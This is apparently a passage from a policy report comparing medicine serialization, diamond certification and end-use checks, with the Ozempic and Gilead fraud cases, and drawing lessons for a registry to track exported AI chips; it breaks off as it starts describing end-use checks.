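Insider collusion is the hardest case, since a dishonest inspector can report that a bad seal is good. The IAEA reduces this risk by dividing the work. According to *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal* (2017), it lets a plant's operators fit seals or remove them, but not both. With the metal caps, one person cuts the wire and staff in Vienna examine the cap, so a bribed inspector would also have to deceive them. The new handheld reader gives a faster answer but may remove that second check, unless someone at headquarters also reviews the images. A seal would have made little difference to the Super Micro audits if the allegedly "friendly" auditor had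 been the only one to examine it.

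## Serial numbers on medicine packs

Serialization means giving every unit of a product its own number and recording it in a registry for later checks. The European Union has required it for prescription medicines since February 2019, and pharmacists in Europe scan billions of packs a year to check their serial numbers. In the United States, each company that sells a pack instead passes a record of the sale to the buyer. Criminals have tried copied serial numbers in Europe and forged sales records in the United States, and a chip registry would face both. The operators of the European system publish how often their checks raise an alarm, but Nvidia has not given that figure for its own chip monitoring.

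### How the European system works

The EU's Falsified Medicines Directive, adopted in 2011, treats a medicine as falsified if its identity, source or history is misrepresented, so it covers genuine packs with forged sales records as well as counterfeits. As the European Commission's *Trends in the falsification of medicinal products* (2024) explains, each pack needs two safety features: a unique identifier encoded in a two-dimensional barcode, and an anti-tampering device that shows whether someone has opened the box.

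The code then goes through these steps:

1. The manufacturer prints the code on the pack and uploads it to a central European hub.
2. The hub sends the data to the national databases of the countries where the pack may be sold.
3. Wholesalers scan packs when there is a significant risk of a fake. They need not scan packs that come straight from the manufacturer or its designated wholesaler.
4. The pharmacist scans the code before handing over the medicine. If the code is on record and still active, the pharmacist cancels it, which the rules call decommissioning.
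5. If the code is unknown, or someone has already cancelled it, the system sends an alert to the manufacturer and others, who have to find out why.

Cancellation is the main defence against copying. *securPharm* (2026), from the German pharmacists' association ABDA, explains that each pack is unique, so a second cancellation sets off an alarm. The alarm does not identify the fake, because if a pharmacist scans the fake first, it passes and the genuine pack sets off the alarm later.

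Industry bodies run the system under the supervision of national regulators, and manufacturers pay for it. The European Medicines Verification Organisation (EMVO) operates the hub. Queirós reports in *EMVO and EMVS Update* that more than 145,000 pharmacies, wholesalers and other users in 31 countries now carry out about 14 billion transactions a year. Greece joined in 2025 and Italy in 2026, after long transition periods.

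The system has two limits that matter for chips. It does not record where a pack is, because its designers only wanted to know whether the code was valid. The Commission also found that the rules for the anti-tampering device are too vague about how to design and check it, which can make it less effective. The code can be checked against a database, but the device relies on a pharmacist noticing damage.

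### How many alerts, and how many fakes

The operators aim for alerts on fewer than 0.05% of scans. Walter (2019), then EMVO's general manager, reported in *The Implementation of the EU Falsified Medicines Directive* that the rate fell from 6.64% in the eleventh week of 2019, about a month after the start, to 1.32% by mid-October. Courtney (2020), in *FMD alerts in 2020*, put the average at around 1% one year after the launch. TraceLink, a software vendor, records 0.18% for February 2022 in its log *European Union Regulatory Updates*, and warns that EMVO changed its method of calculation in 2021, so the earlier and later figures are not directly comparable. Queirós gives 0.08% for December 2025. Some countries have lower rates, such as Finland, where the operator, Fimvo (2026), reported about 0.01% for 2025.

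The usefulness of an alert also depends on how common fakes are. EMVO's *European Medicines Verification Organisation Medicines Verification System Goes Live Across EU* cites a Commission estimate, made for the Directive's impact assessment, that about 0.005% of medicines in Europe's legal supply chain were counterfeit, or 50 packs in a million. The last column below shows the best possible case, assuming that the estimate is right, each pack is scanned once and every fake sets off an alert.

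| Period | Alert rate | Alerts per million scans | Largest share of alerts that could be fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 6.64% | 66,400 | 0.08% |
| June 2019 | 2.67% | 26,700 | 0.2% |
| Mid-October 2019 | 1.32% | 13,200 | 0.4% |
| Early 2020 | about 1% | 10,000 | 0.5% |
| February 2022 | 0.18% | 1,800 | 3% |
| December 2025 | 0.08% | 800 | 6% |
| Finland, 2025 | about 0.01% | 100 | 50% |

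Even now, on these generous assumptions, at least 94 of every 100 alerts across Europe are false. The true share is probably higher, because the European Medicines Agency (EMA) counted only 11 confirmed cases of fakes between 2019 and the Commission's report in July 2024. In one week of October 2019, the system produced 1.5 million alerts.

Those two numbers do not give a rate, because one case can involve many packs and the agency's count includes only medicines that the EU authorizes centrally. Member states handle the rest, and they classify suspected and confirmed cases so differently that the Commission could not add them up. Nobody has published how many alerts across Europe proved to be real falsifications.

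The detection rate is just as uncertain. Courtney reported that pharmacies and others were scanning over 130 million packs a week in 2020, or nearly 7 billion a year. If 0.005% of those were fake, there would have been about 340,000 fake packs a year, far more than the confirmed cases. The old estimate may have been much too high. Or the system may have pushed fakes out to unauthorized websites and other illegal sellers, where the Commission says most cases turn up. Some fakes may instead be getting through, which the Commission accepts is possible. All the national regulators that answered its survey thought their legal supply chain was already safe before the rules took effect. That favours the explanation that the estimate was too high, although the regulators would have had trouble knowing about fakes that nobody had caught.

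### What the false alarms did

Most of the early alerts had ordinary causes. Courtney describes manufacturers who had not uploaded all their serial numbers, and pharmacy software that changed capital letters to lowercase or misread dates. Pharmacists also scanned the same pack twice, and in the database a second scan of a genuine pack looks the same as the first scan of a copy.

Regulators could not let false alerts stop the supply of medicine. In 2019, RAPS, a professional body for regulatory affairs staff, reported EMVO's warning that a 3% rate of false alerts might leave up to 2,000 products in short supply. EMVO wanted that rate cut at least a hundredfold before authorities insisted on withholding packs that raised alerts. Most countries therefore declared a "stabilisation period", in which pharmacists could check such a pack and still dispense it. The Belgian regulator, FAMHP, let pharmacists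 dispense these packs while the national operator assessed the alert.

During those periods, an alert started an inquiry, but the patient could still receive the medicine. The periods lasted far longer than planned. In March 2024, five years after the start, six member states still allowed pharmacists to dispense packs with alerts.

The alarms also discouraged scanning. Some pharmacists admitted to the Commission's researchers that they did not cancel packs when dispensing them, because the alerts caused delays and annoyed patients. Hospital pharmacies found scanning packs one at a time too much work. In September 2023, users had failed to cancel 26% of the medicines that carried the safety features. Skipped scans are the most damaging effect of a high false-alarm rate, because they also reduce the detection rate. A pharmacist who doesn't scan can't catch a fake, and the genuine code stays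 active after its pack has gone.

The share of packs cancelled had risen to 90% by December 2025, and the alert rate had fallen by more than half since January 2023. The operators worked on uploads and scanner settings, and changed some of the rules for repeat scans. Finland, for example, stopped raising an alert for the first few repeats at a single location, where the most likely cause is someone scanning the same box again.

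Finland's pharmacies and wholesalers run around 450,000 checks on a typical weekday, so an alert rate of 0.01% means about 45 alerts a day for the whole country, few enough for people to look into each one. Fimvo, the operator, says in *What stood out about 2025?* (2026) that the supply chain kept falsified medicines out of the Finnish distribution system that year. That may be true, but Fimvo would say the same if a fake had gone through unnoticed.

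### The American system

The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 tracks the ownership of a pack. When a manufacturer sells to a wholesaler, or a wholesaler to a pharmacy, the seller gives the buyer a record of the transaction. The full chain of these records, which the trade still calls a pedigree, should lead back to the manufacturer. In the final stage of the act's requirements, according to the consultancy Freyr, companies exchange the records electronically for each package, including its product code, serial number, lot number and expiry date. The buyer can then compare the record with the barcode on the package that arrives.

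According to the law firm note on Mondaq, that final stage also requires wholesalers to verify returned packs before reselling them and pharmacies to do more to verify suspicious ones. Unlike the European rules, the act does not require the pharmacist to cancel the number when the patient gets the medicine.

The final stage was due to take effect in November 2023, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the industry a one-year "stabilization period" and then further exemptions. These ended in May 2025 for manufacturers and repackagers, in August for wholesalers and in November for larger pharmacies. The FDA's letter, *DSCSA Exemptions from Certain Requirements Under Section 582 of the FD&C Act* (2024), exempted small pharmacies until November 27, 2026.

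That date has now passed too, but in August 2026 the agency extended the exemption by a year, to November 27, 2027, while it finishes assessing small pharmacies. Under FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act*, it applies to any pharmacy whose owner has 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and technicians, along with its trading partners where relevant. The relief is automatic and covers only some of the enhanced requirements, according to *A Refill on Relief*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. A small pharmacy can keep using its current methods but still has to meet the rest of the law.

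As a result, companies at one end of the supply chain are well equipped, while many small pharmacies at the other end may not yet compare packages with electronic records. Pharmaceutical Commerce (2026) calls package-level tracing a persistent difficulty, especially for pharmacies with few resources. The size of the gap is unclear. The FDA's page on the exemptions gives no compliance rate and no figure for how often records match the packages that arrive, so the gap can't be compared with the European alert rates.

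### The Ozempic pens

In October 2023 European regulators warned of fake pens of Ozempic, a diabetes medicine that had become scarce because of demand for weight loss. The fakes carried German labels and, according to the European Medicines Agency, batch numbers, barcodes and serial numbers from genuine packs. When someone scanned the fakes, the system showed the serial numbers as inactive, probably because a pharmacist or exporter had already cancelled them.

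EDQM's *OMCL confirms falsification of Ozempic® batches* describes laboratory tests that found a fast-acting insulin in the fake pens instead of semaglutide, the medicine's real ingredient. According to PTA IN LOVE's *Ozempic-Fälschung*, a report on a German news site for pharmacy staff, the forgers seem to have relabelled cheaper insulin pens and produced only the outer box themselves. BASG's *Warning about counterfeit medicinal product Ozempic®* (2023), from the Austrian regulator, said the fake box was difficult or impossible to recognize by eye, but the pen inside was plainly the wrong colour.

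The best-documented consignment had 199 packs. According to a complaint from the regional authority in Freiburg, reported by PTA IN LOVE, the packs went from an Austrian wholesaler through a wholesaler in south-west Germany to a dealer in Britain, arriving in early September 2023. The dealer recognized them as fakes. The UK regulator, MHRA (2023), found the pens at two British wholesalers, which had bought them from legitimate suppliers in Austria and Germany. It recalled and accounted for all of them before any reached a UK patient.

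It is unclear which check caught the packs. EMA credits the scan but does not say who did it, and the Directive stopped applying in Great Britain in January 2021. The British dealer may instead have opened a box and looked at the pen. The packs seem to have already passed through at least two wholesalers on the continent, but it is not public whether either scanned them or, if so, what the scan showed.

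The response took about five weeks. European Pharmaceutical Review reports that Germany's federal regulator took over coordination on October 11. The Austrian warning followed a day later, and EMA and the MHRA made their announcements on October 18. Prosecutors opened an investigation into the German wholesaler on suspicion of trading in the fakes. Public information doesn't show whether anyone there knew they were fake, so this may be a case of insider collusion or just carelessness.

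The copying was crude. The Austrian regulator listed two copied serial numbers, each with its genuine batch. If those two numbers cover the whole consignment, each appeared on an average of about 100 boxes. According to a follow-up report by PTA IN LOVE, the German regulator said it had found no more packs with the known copied number and no fakes with other numbers. If the boxes had gone to pharmacies that scanned them, at most one box per number could have passed, and none could have passed once the genuine packs' codes were inactive.

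Even so, the German authorities at first asked pharmacists to open every box of Ozempic and look at the pen rather than rely on the scan. Some months later they withdrew the request, partly because any attempt to cancel the known number again would set off an alarm at once.

An Austrian patient went to hospital with dangerously low blood sugar and a seizure. PTA IN LOVE reports that the people affected had obtained their pens from a cosmetic doctor, a route on which nobody had to scan the packs. BASG's *Warnung vor gefälschten Ozempic® (Semaglutid) und Saxenda® (Liraglutid) Fertigpens* (2023), a letter to doctors and pharmacists, says that a few of the fakes that the manufacturer knew of worldwide had involved authorized pharmacies, including some in the EU. It does not say whether those pharmacies had scanned the packs.

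Fake Ozempic also appeared in the regulated US supply chain in December 2023. According to a World Health Organization (WHO) alert, the combination of batch and serial number on the product did not match the manufacturer's records. Checking that combination against the records would have been enough to expose the fake, without waiting for a second pack with the same serial number to appear.

### The HIV medicines

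The second fraud mostly used real bottles. Gilead Sciences, an American drug company, sued a network of distributors, pharmacies and individuals over its HIV medicines in July 2021, and the case became public in January 2022. The suit named 140 companies and people in 13 states, according to *Fake HIV medication has made its way to U.S. pharmacies* (2022) by the Partnership for Safe Medicines, which campaigns against counterfeits. Gilead alleged that they had sold pharmacies 85,247 bottles, worth more than $250 million, with forged tracing documents. The network allegedly bought bottles back from patients, cleaned them and resold them as new.

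Fierce Pharma's *After Gilead and J&J lawsuits, distributor Safe Chain sees its owners charged* reports that Gilead found an antipsychotic drug in some bottles. But for most of the goods, only the pedigree, the record of a bottle's history, was forged. A bottle that a patient has sold back still carries the manufacturer's genuine serial number.

The wholesaler Safe Chain Solutions was at the centre of the case. The Hospitalist reports that Gilead and Safe Chain knew of a suspect bottle by August 2020, and that Safe Chain repeatedly refused to name its supplier or provide the pedigree. A timeline of the criminal case by the Partnership for Safe Medicines, a campaign group, includes a message about disputed pedigrees in which one owner, Adam Brosius, joked to another, "just fill in whatever info you want". Pharmacies had already returned several suspect bottles when he sent it.

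In April 2021 Gilead told Safe Chain's lawyers that, based on the pedigrees the wholesaler had supplied, none of its Gilead stock was legitimate. Gilead could tell because a pedigree has to start with a sale by the manufacturer, and the manufacturer knows whom it sold to. Pharmacies and other later buyers had only the pedigrees to go by. Three months later Gilead obtained an injunction and raided Safe Chain's warehouse. pharmaphorum's *Gilead takes legal action against counterfeit HIV drug network* reports that Gilead and US law enforcement seized thousands of bottles from 17 locations in nine states.

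The criminal case moved much more slowly. Prosecutors charged the three owners in June 2024, nearly four years after the first known warning. Brosius pleaded guilty in April 2025 and received eight years in prison, according to Partnership for Safe Medicines. A Florida jury convicted the other two, brothers Charles and Patrick Boyd, in October 2025, according to Securing Industry's *Drug distributor owners convicted in fake meds case*. The counts included conspiracy to traffic in medical products with false documentation. The case is under appeal.

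Partnership for Safe Medicines (2026) asks whether patients suffered harm in the three years between Gilead's raid and the indictment and argues that a few well-placed FDA inspections would have exposed the business much earlier. The Partnership is an advocacy group, but the dates support its argument.

| | Ozempic pens | HIV medicines |
|---|---|---|
| What was false | The medicine, the pen's label and the box | Mostly the sales history |
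| Serial number | Genuine, copied onto fakes | Genuine bottles, by and large |
| What exposed it | A scan showing inactive numbers, or a look at the pen | Pharmacy returns, then the manufacturer's check of the pedigrees |
| Delay | About five weeks from arrival in Britain to the first warnings | 11 months from first warning to the raid, nearly four years to charges |
| Insiders | A wholesaler under investigation | A wholesaler's three owners, one by guilty plea and two convicted |

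In 2020 and 2021 the American system did not yet require electronic records for each package, so the case does not test the present rules. Electronic records should make a false pedigree harder to pass off, since a buyer could check the serial number with the manufacturer. They would work less well against a genuine bottle that a pharmacy had already dispensed to a patient, unless someone noticed that the same number had been sold twice. The European system would probably have stopped most of the resold bottles at the second pharmacy, because the first pharmacist would have cancelled their serial numbers. But it keeps no full record of owners that investigators could use to trace the bottles to their source.

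### What carries over to chips

The copied Ozempic serial numbers failed the check because the original packs had already left circulation. A registry of chips could catch copied numbers in the same way if owners reported scrapped chips and the registry cancelled their numbers. It could also catch them if two chips with the same identity reported from different places. Both methods depend on the original being reported to the registry at some point. When smugglers copy the serial number of a server already in China onto a machine elsewhere, as The Information reported, nobody will ever scan the original for a regulator, so only the copy is visible and its number looks valid.

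Medicine packs also differ from chips because a pharmacist dispenses each one only once, usually within a year or two of manufacture, and can check it and cancel its number then. A chip runs for years and may change owners several times. Checking it only at installation would be like scanning a pack only at the wholesaler, so a chip registry would need to repeat its checks and treat a missed one as a warning. The European system raises no alert when a pack's number is never cancelled, which still happens with about a tenth of packs.

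Skipped scans do little harm in a pharmacy. Pharmacists skip them because they are busy, and they usually have no stake in the fraud. With chips, the last person in the supply chain is the customer, who may be the smuggler and would skip the check to avoid being caught.

Unlike medicine packs, chips have signing keys that they can use to prove their identity. If packs had such keys, the Ozempic forgers would have needed the secret key from each genuine pack they wanted to imitate. But an inspector who reads only the sticker on a boxed server, as in the alleged Super Micro label swaps, can be fooled in the same way as a wholesaler who looks only at the outside of an Ozempic box.

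Keys would not have stopped the HIV medicine fraud, though, and that fraud more closely resembles how chips reach China. The alleged Super Micro scheme also involved sending real goods with false papers. Gilead found the flaw by comparing the paperwork with its own sales, and chip designers could do the same for the first sale. After that, they would depend on resellers' records, and a reseller like Safe Chain would supply false ones. Buyers would have to check each record with the company named in it instead of relying on the seller's copy.

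The European alert rates suggest how many false alerts a chip registry would have to resolve. If a regulator checked a million exported chips every week, a false alert rate of 0.08% would produce 800 alerts a week, and the March 2019 rate of 6.64% would produce 66,400. Grouping the chips by server would cut both figures, and a chip that failed once could try again, which a pharmacist with a patient at the counter can't always do. But the European operators took almost seven years to bring the rate down from 6.64% to 0.08%, even with mostly willing users. For much of that time, regulators in many countries let people dispense packs that had failed the check. In the first years of a new chip scheme, a smuggler could likewise blame failed checks on ordinary errors.

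## Diamond certificates and engraved report numbers

Unlike a medicine pack, which gets its number at the factory, a diamond comes out of the ground without one. Governments instead certify packages of rough (uncut) diamonds under the Kimberley Process. Laboratories issue a report on each polished diamond they examine and can engrave the report's number on the stone. Fraudsters have evaded both methods, sometimes with help from people who worked on the records.

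### How the Kimberley Process works

The Kimberley Process aims to keep conflict diamonds, rough stones that rebel groups sell to pay for wars, out of the legal trade. Governments adopted its rules in November 2002, according to the UK government's *Conflict Diamonds and the Kimberley Process*, and the scheme took effect the next year. About 80 countries have written the rules into their own law, according to *A Guide to the Kimberley Process* (2013) by the KP Civil Society Coalition, a network of campaign groups that monitors the scheme. These countries may trade rough diamonds only with one another.

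Every export has to go through a government office. According to the Responsible Jewellery Council's *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme and WDC SoW*, the office verifies where the stones came from, packs them in a tamper-resistant container and issues a numbered certificate that describes the contents and the country of origin. The importing country's authorities then check the certificate.

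The exporting office has to rely on its country's controls to cover everything that happened before the stones arrived. Where people dig for diamonds by hand in remote areas, officials seldom see a stone until it has passed through several dealers.

The Kimberley Process also checks whole countries. Participants report how many carats they mine, import and export, and the Kimberley Process publishes the figures every year. Participants also accept peer reviews, in which a team from other governments, the industry and campaign groups visits to examine their controls.

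### Why it tracks parcels

The certificate covers a parcel, which the scheme's text, reproduced by EU Monitor, defines as "one or more diamonds that are packed together and that are not individualised". Certifying parcels is more practical than certifying single stones because most rough diamonds are small and many are cheap, so measuring each one could cost more than it is worth. Traders also sort stones by size and quality and mix them again at each sale, and a number engraved on a rough stone would probably disappear when a cutter polished it.

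A Kimberley Process certificate gives the weight, value and origin of a parcel but cannot identify any stone in it. If someone swaps the stones after they are packed, only the sealed container or an unusually careful examination is likely to reveal it. Mixing stones from different countries also obscures their origin. Until March 2025 the EU accepted certificates that described a parcel as "mixed origin" without naming the countries, according to the European Commission's *Restrictions on Diamonds* (2025). The Kimberley Process doesn't cover polished diamonds, so its controls end at the cutting workshop.

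### Forged certificates

The World Diamond Council's *Although False KP Certificates Are Rare* reports that most of the false certificates discovered never accompany any diamonds. Criminals posing as small producers send a dealer a digital copy of a false certificate and offer him a bargain. The fraud fails when the dealer asks his national authority to confirm the document. The Kimberley Process has published a warning about fake certificates from the Democratic Republic of Congo presented to traders.

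A few forgeries have turned up in real trade. National Jeweler's *Fake KP Certificate Spotted in Hong Kong* (2016) reports that Hong Kong customs officers noticed a false certificate on a shipment from Sierra Leone in April 2016. The US State Department described two counterfeits involving imports to the United States, one spotted by customs and the other reported by a customs brokerage. To spot forgeries, officers need to know many designs, since each country made its own certificate. The World Diamond Council's *WDC Newsletter 43* attributes this variety to the UN resolution behind the scheme, which called for a system based on national systems.

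The World Diamond Council's claim that forgeries are rare covers only those that someone noticed, and the council is an industry body that benefits when people trust the certificates. But the claim is plausible, because an importer can expose a forgery by asking the country that supposedly issued it. Asking would not reveal that an official had issued a genuine certificate for smuggled stones. A low number of forgeries could mean that there is little smuggling, or that smugglers find it easier to get real certificates.

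### Mismatched trade statistics

Every legal export of rough diamonds should appear in another country's figures as an import. Export and import totals still differ, partly for innocent reasons. Some shipments leave in December and arrive in January, and two officials may value the same parcel differently. Weight is a better basis for comparison than value because it does not depend on a judgment of price.

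Reviewers can use a mismatch in the statistics to decide which country to visit. In 2004 the Kimberley Process removed the Republic of the Congo after a review team found that the country was exporting far more diamonds than its own mines and recorded imports could explain. This is probably the clearest success for the statistics and peer reviews, but the discrepancy was enormous, and smaller ones are harder to interpret.

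The statistics can also miss stones that someone carries over a border before any official has recorded them. If a dealer there declares them as local production, both countries' exports and imports will still match, and only the neighbour's mining figures might look too high.

### The Central African Republic

The Kimberley Process banned rough diamond exports from the Central African Republic in May 2013, two months after a coup. A UN expert panel estimated that smugglers had since taken out 140,000 carats, worth $24 million (Max, 2015, *UN Panel Says Illegal Diamond Trafficking Still Financing CAR Conflict*). All sides in the war were profiting from the trade, and the stones were going to neighbouring countries, including Cameroon and Chad.

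The estimate works out to about $171 a carat. The 140,000 carats weigh only 28 kg, and a single eight-chip AI server weighs several times as much.

Reports of the estimate disagree about the period it covers. Max gives it as the total since the ban, but *Blood diamonds still at Central African mining sector’s heart*, from November 2014, gives the same number of carats for "this year". Since the figure was already public by then, it can cover 18 months at most:

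| Period covered | Carats smuggled per year |
|---|---|
| May 2013 to November 2014 | about 93,000 |
| January to November 2014 | about 168,000 |

Either way, the panel's estimate shows that the ban did not stop the trade. It is not a detection rate, because the participants tried to hide the trade, and nobody knows how many stones the country's miners dug up in those months or how many of the smuggled ones later received certificates elsewhere.

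Traders interviewed for Global Witness' *A Game of Stones* spoke openly about how easy it was to smuggle diamonds out. Many seemed unaware of the restrictions, and those who knew about them seemed able to get around them.

The Kimberley Process later lifted the ban in some areas. JewelleryNet reported that eight districts had been approved for export while 16 still faced restrictions. This is hard for a system that certifies parcels, because officials have to know which district each stone came from before they pack it. The UN Panel of Experts (2023) found that armed groups were still causing trouble, though not systematically, in areas that the Central African Republic's government had proposed for approval. The Kimberley Process fully readmitted the country in November 2024, according to Mabuza's *Central African Republic Rejoins Kimberley Process After Eleven-Year Suspension* (2024).

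### Copied numbers on polished stones

Polished diamonds are valuable enough to examine individually. The Gemological Institute of America (GIA), a nonprofit laboratory, measures a stone, grades its colour, clarity and cut, and keeps the results in a database. It can engrave the report number on the girdle, the narrow band around the stone's widest part. A buyer can read the number under magnification and look up the report.

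Laboratory-grown diamonds are real diamonds that look the same as natural ones to the naked eye but sell for much less. Fraudsters have engraved some of them with numbers from GIA reports on natural diamonds.

*Synthetic Diamond Fraudulently Inscribed To Match Natural Diamond Report* (Breeding and Ardon, 2017) describes a stone that someone had submitted for an updated report. The report number engraved on it was genuine but belonged to a natural diamond that GIA had graded in 2015. The two weighed almost the same, but the submitted stone was two grades worse in both colour and clarity. Infrared measurements showed that they were different stones, because the original diamond contained clusters of nitrogen and the submitted one contained boron. The engraving was also in a font that GIA does not use.

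A later imitation matched its original more closely. *CVD Laboratory-Grown Diamond with Counterfeit GIA Inscription* (Barrie and Eaton-Magaña, 2021) describes a 3.07-carat stone with a report number from 2018. The stone was only one colour grade and two clarity grades below the original. GIA's May 2021 release, *Procedures detect counterfeit inscriptions*, describes a laboratory-grown diamond whose measurements matched those of the natural diamond it imitated to within hundredths of a millimetre.

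*HPHT-Processed Diamonds with Counterfeit Inscriptions* (2025) describes four stones with false report numbers that GIA's Dubai laboratory received in 2025. Two were laboratory-grown, and the other two were natural diamonds treated with heat and pressure to improve their colour.

| Published | Stones | Difference in the engraving | Difference in the infrared measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 laboratory-grown | Wrong font | Yes |
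| 2021 | 1 laboratory-grown | Yes, under a microscope | Yes |
| 2025 | 2 laboratory-grown, 2 treated natural | Wrong fonts and placement | Yes, all 4 |

GIA identified all six by both methods, but the infrared evidence is stronger because it depends on nitrogen inside the diamond, whereas a more skilful engraver could get the number right.

Matching weight and grades are weak evidence that a diamond belongs to a report, because many diamonds share them. National Jeweler's *Another Diamond with Fake GIA Inscription Surfaces* describes a stone at HRD Antwerp, a Belgian laboratory, whose weight, cut and final clarity grade all agreed with the report. The graders then compared its tiny internal flaws with those on record and found them "quite similar" but not identical, so the laboratory concluded that the engraved number was false.

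The six-out-of-six result covers only stones that somebody chose to send to GIA, so it is not a detection rate either. Breeding and Ardon believe the client in their case had already noticed that something was wrong. A false stone that satisfies its buyer never reaches a laboratory. GIA (2024) reported an increase in counterfeit inscriptions but gave no count. It estimated that India had almost 7,000 reactors making up to a million carats of laboratory-grown diamonds a month, which indicates how much material is available to fraudsters, not how much they use.

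GIA responded by offering a same-day service to check whether a diamond matches the report for its number. It also suggests Match iD, a device that compares an engraving with the report in its database. The device should be useful in a shop, but GIA's 2025 account gives no error rate.

The imitations now include rough stones. IDEX Online's *GIA Impostor Alert* reported in August 2026 that GIA had received a 6.87-carat laboratory-grown diamond shaped to look like a natural crystal, apparently the first of its kind. In November, IDEX Online's *Pink 6ct Lab Grown Etched to Resemble Natural Rough* described a second, whose maker had also etched the surface to imitate natural marks. GIA identified both with laser tests and other laboratory methods. An official who checks a parcel mainly by its weight and paperwork would be much less likely to detect them.

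### Insiders at the laboratory

In the copied-number cases, GIA's records were correct, but the stones were not the ones those records described. GIA has also had two scandals in which its records of genuine stones were wrong.

In 2005 GIA faced allegations that dealers had bribed laboratory staff to inflate their diamonds' grades. It investigated and dismissed four employees that year. There seems to be no reliable public count of the stones involved. Such fraud is hard to measure because colour and clarity grades depend partly on the grader's judgement. Two honest graders may differ by one grade, so a small, paid-for improvement can look like an ordinary disagreement.

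In the second case, GIA cancelled its reports on 1,042 diamonds in October 2015, after someone gained unauthorized remote access to its grading database (GIA, 2015). Clients had submitted the diamonds mainly to GIA's Indian laboratory. According to National Jeweler's *GIA Invalidates 1,042 Reports Due to Hacking*, the culprits were one or more former employees of Tata Consultancy Services, the contractor that supported GIA's databases. They changed colour or clarity grades for outside parties after the graders had finished but before GIA printed the reports.

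GIA's *Invalidated Reports Update* (2015) announced three days later that two former employees of the contractor were in custody. GIA also published the client accounts that had submitted the diamonds. Jeweller Magazine's *More GIA diamond fraud arrests* later reported a total of eight arrests.

Because of the timing of the changes, a buyer who looked up the report number would have found the same false grade in GIA's database as on the printed report. Only a new examination of the diamond could have revealed the error, so GIA asked anyone holding one of the stones to return it.

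GIA's internal controls found the discrepancies, so the institute must have had something to compare the altered entries with, perhaps a separate record of the original grades. The 1,042 stones are only those that the controls caught, and other changes might have gone unnoticed.

### Russian diamonds

Since January 2024 the EU has banned diamonds from Russia as part of a joint effort with the G7. The ban later extended to Russian stones cut in other countries, first those of at least one carat and then, from September 2024, those of at least half a carat. The European Commission puts Russia's annual revenue from diamonds at about €4 billion.

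A spectrometer can tell a laboratory-grown diamond from a natural one, but no generally accepted test can tell which country a natural diamond came from. The origin exists only in the records. The EU therefore planned to trace each stone from the mine to the polished gem. JCK (2024), a jewellery trade magazine, describes a system that would have used a blockchain to certify the origin of every rough and polished import above half a carat. The deadline for polished stones kept moving:

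| Planned start | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | The EU postponed the system to March 2025 to allow more time to set it up |
| March 2025 | The EU postponed it again, to January 2026, for polished stones |
| January 2026 | Importers began signing a statement instead |
| No date | A mandatory digital tracing system |

Rapaport's *EU Delays Traceability Rules, Requires Specific Mining Origin on Certs* (2025) attributes the second delay to uncertainty about the rules and an industry that was not ready. The Commission attributed the third to a lack of agreement between countries about what evidence to require. Jeffay's *Stricter Rules to Outlaw Russian Diamonds* (2025) calls the signed statements an interim step towards a digital system. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026) made the statements part of the law from April 24, 2026. Mayer Brown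 (2026), a law firm, summarizes the change as statements "instead of certificates".

Rough and polished diamonds now face different checks. Rough stones of half a carat or more still go to a government office in Antwerp, which examines them, issues a certificate with a 35-digit number and stores the certificate in a registry. Belgium already handles 99.99% of the EU's rough imports, so nearly all of them can pass through one office.

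Importers of polished stones must declare that the diamonds are not Russian and that they have taken reasonable steps to verify this. According to the *Quick step-by-step plan* from the Antwerp World Diamond Centre (AWDC), a trade body, a supplier's own declaration can serve as evidence, and importers must make an effort to verify origin but need not guarantee the result. An AWDC spokesperson told JCK (2025) that importers must keep the email that proves they asked.

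Belgian officials back this up with random spot checks, which they began on May 4, 2026. According to AWDC's *UPDATE Spotchecks by the FPS Economy on imports of polished diamonds* (2026), the checks take place before the diamonds clear customs, and incomplete documents can delay a shipment. The checks should catch careless importers, but a supplier who lies consistently would be much harder to expose. There seem to be no published results yet.

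Old stock further complicates enforcement. The EU exempts diamonds of any origin that were outside Russia before the relevant stage of the ban, if the importer can prove the date. The United States has a similar waiver. Diamond World's *US extends deadline for Russian diamond import ban by one year* reports an extension to September 2026, and IDEX Online's *US Extends Russian Diamond Import Waiver to 2027* reports that the US added another year in August 2026. Two identical Russian diamonds may therefore differ in legal status only because they left the country at different times.

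Russia's deputy finance minister, Alexei Moiseev, said in November 2026 that he could not imagine how anyone could check every diamond's origin (Kommersant, *Минфин ожидает подорожания бриллиантов в странах G7*, 2026). He has an interest in the ban failing, and the Antwerp office does check rough stones. But for now, the EU has given up on anything stronger than paperwork for polished stones.

### What carries over to chips

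An engraved number on a diamond, like a serial-number sticker on a server, identifies the object only if someone compares the object itself with the record. GIA does this by measuring the stone again. For a chip, the equivalent would be checking a reply signed with its stored key, or a hardware fingerprint if one proves reliable enough. Checking only the chip's model would not be enough, because many chips share a model, just as many diamonds share a weight.

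Diamonds are easier to check than chips in some ways. A laboratory can examine a diamond without the owner's help, and the nitrogen in the stone does not change with ordinary wear. A chip has to be running to be checked, and its fingerprint may drift. Diamond buyers also have a reason to check, because they lose money on a false stone, whereas the buyer of a smuggled chip may be part of the fraud.

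Regulators can certify chips individually, rather than in parcels like rough diamonds, because each chip has its own identity from the factory and doesn't need to be cut up before use. They would lose this advantage if export papers listed only the number and type of servers in a shipment, as they often do now.

GIA does not sell the diamonds it grades, yet in the 2015 case contractors altered its records. A chip registry run by an independent body, as proposed, could also be tampered with, so it would need random audits and a second set of factory records held by someone else.

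A chip's true owner, like a diamond's country of origin, can be learned only from documents and what people say. The EU's statements for polished diamonds depend on the same kind of assurance that Company-1 allegedly gave Super Micro by claiming to be the end user.

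## End-use checks and machine tools that detect being moved

A buyer's written promise about who will use a product is more reliable if someone checks it in person. BIS officers make such visits in dozens of countries. Some makers of machine tools, the computer-controlled lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts, fit a device that disables the machine if anyone moves it. Precision machine tools can make parts for missiles and nuclear weapons as well as for cars, so governments control them, like AI chips, as dual-use goods. Government watchdogs have studied the visits in some detail, but the makers publish little about how well their devices work.

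### How an end-use check works

BIS makes two kinds of end-use check. A pre-licence check takes place before the goods leave and tests whether the foreign buyer is genuine. A post-shipment verification tests whether delivered goods are present and in their declared use. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), a review of controls on Russia and Belarus by the department's own watchdog, a check has five steps:

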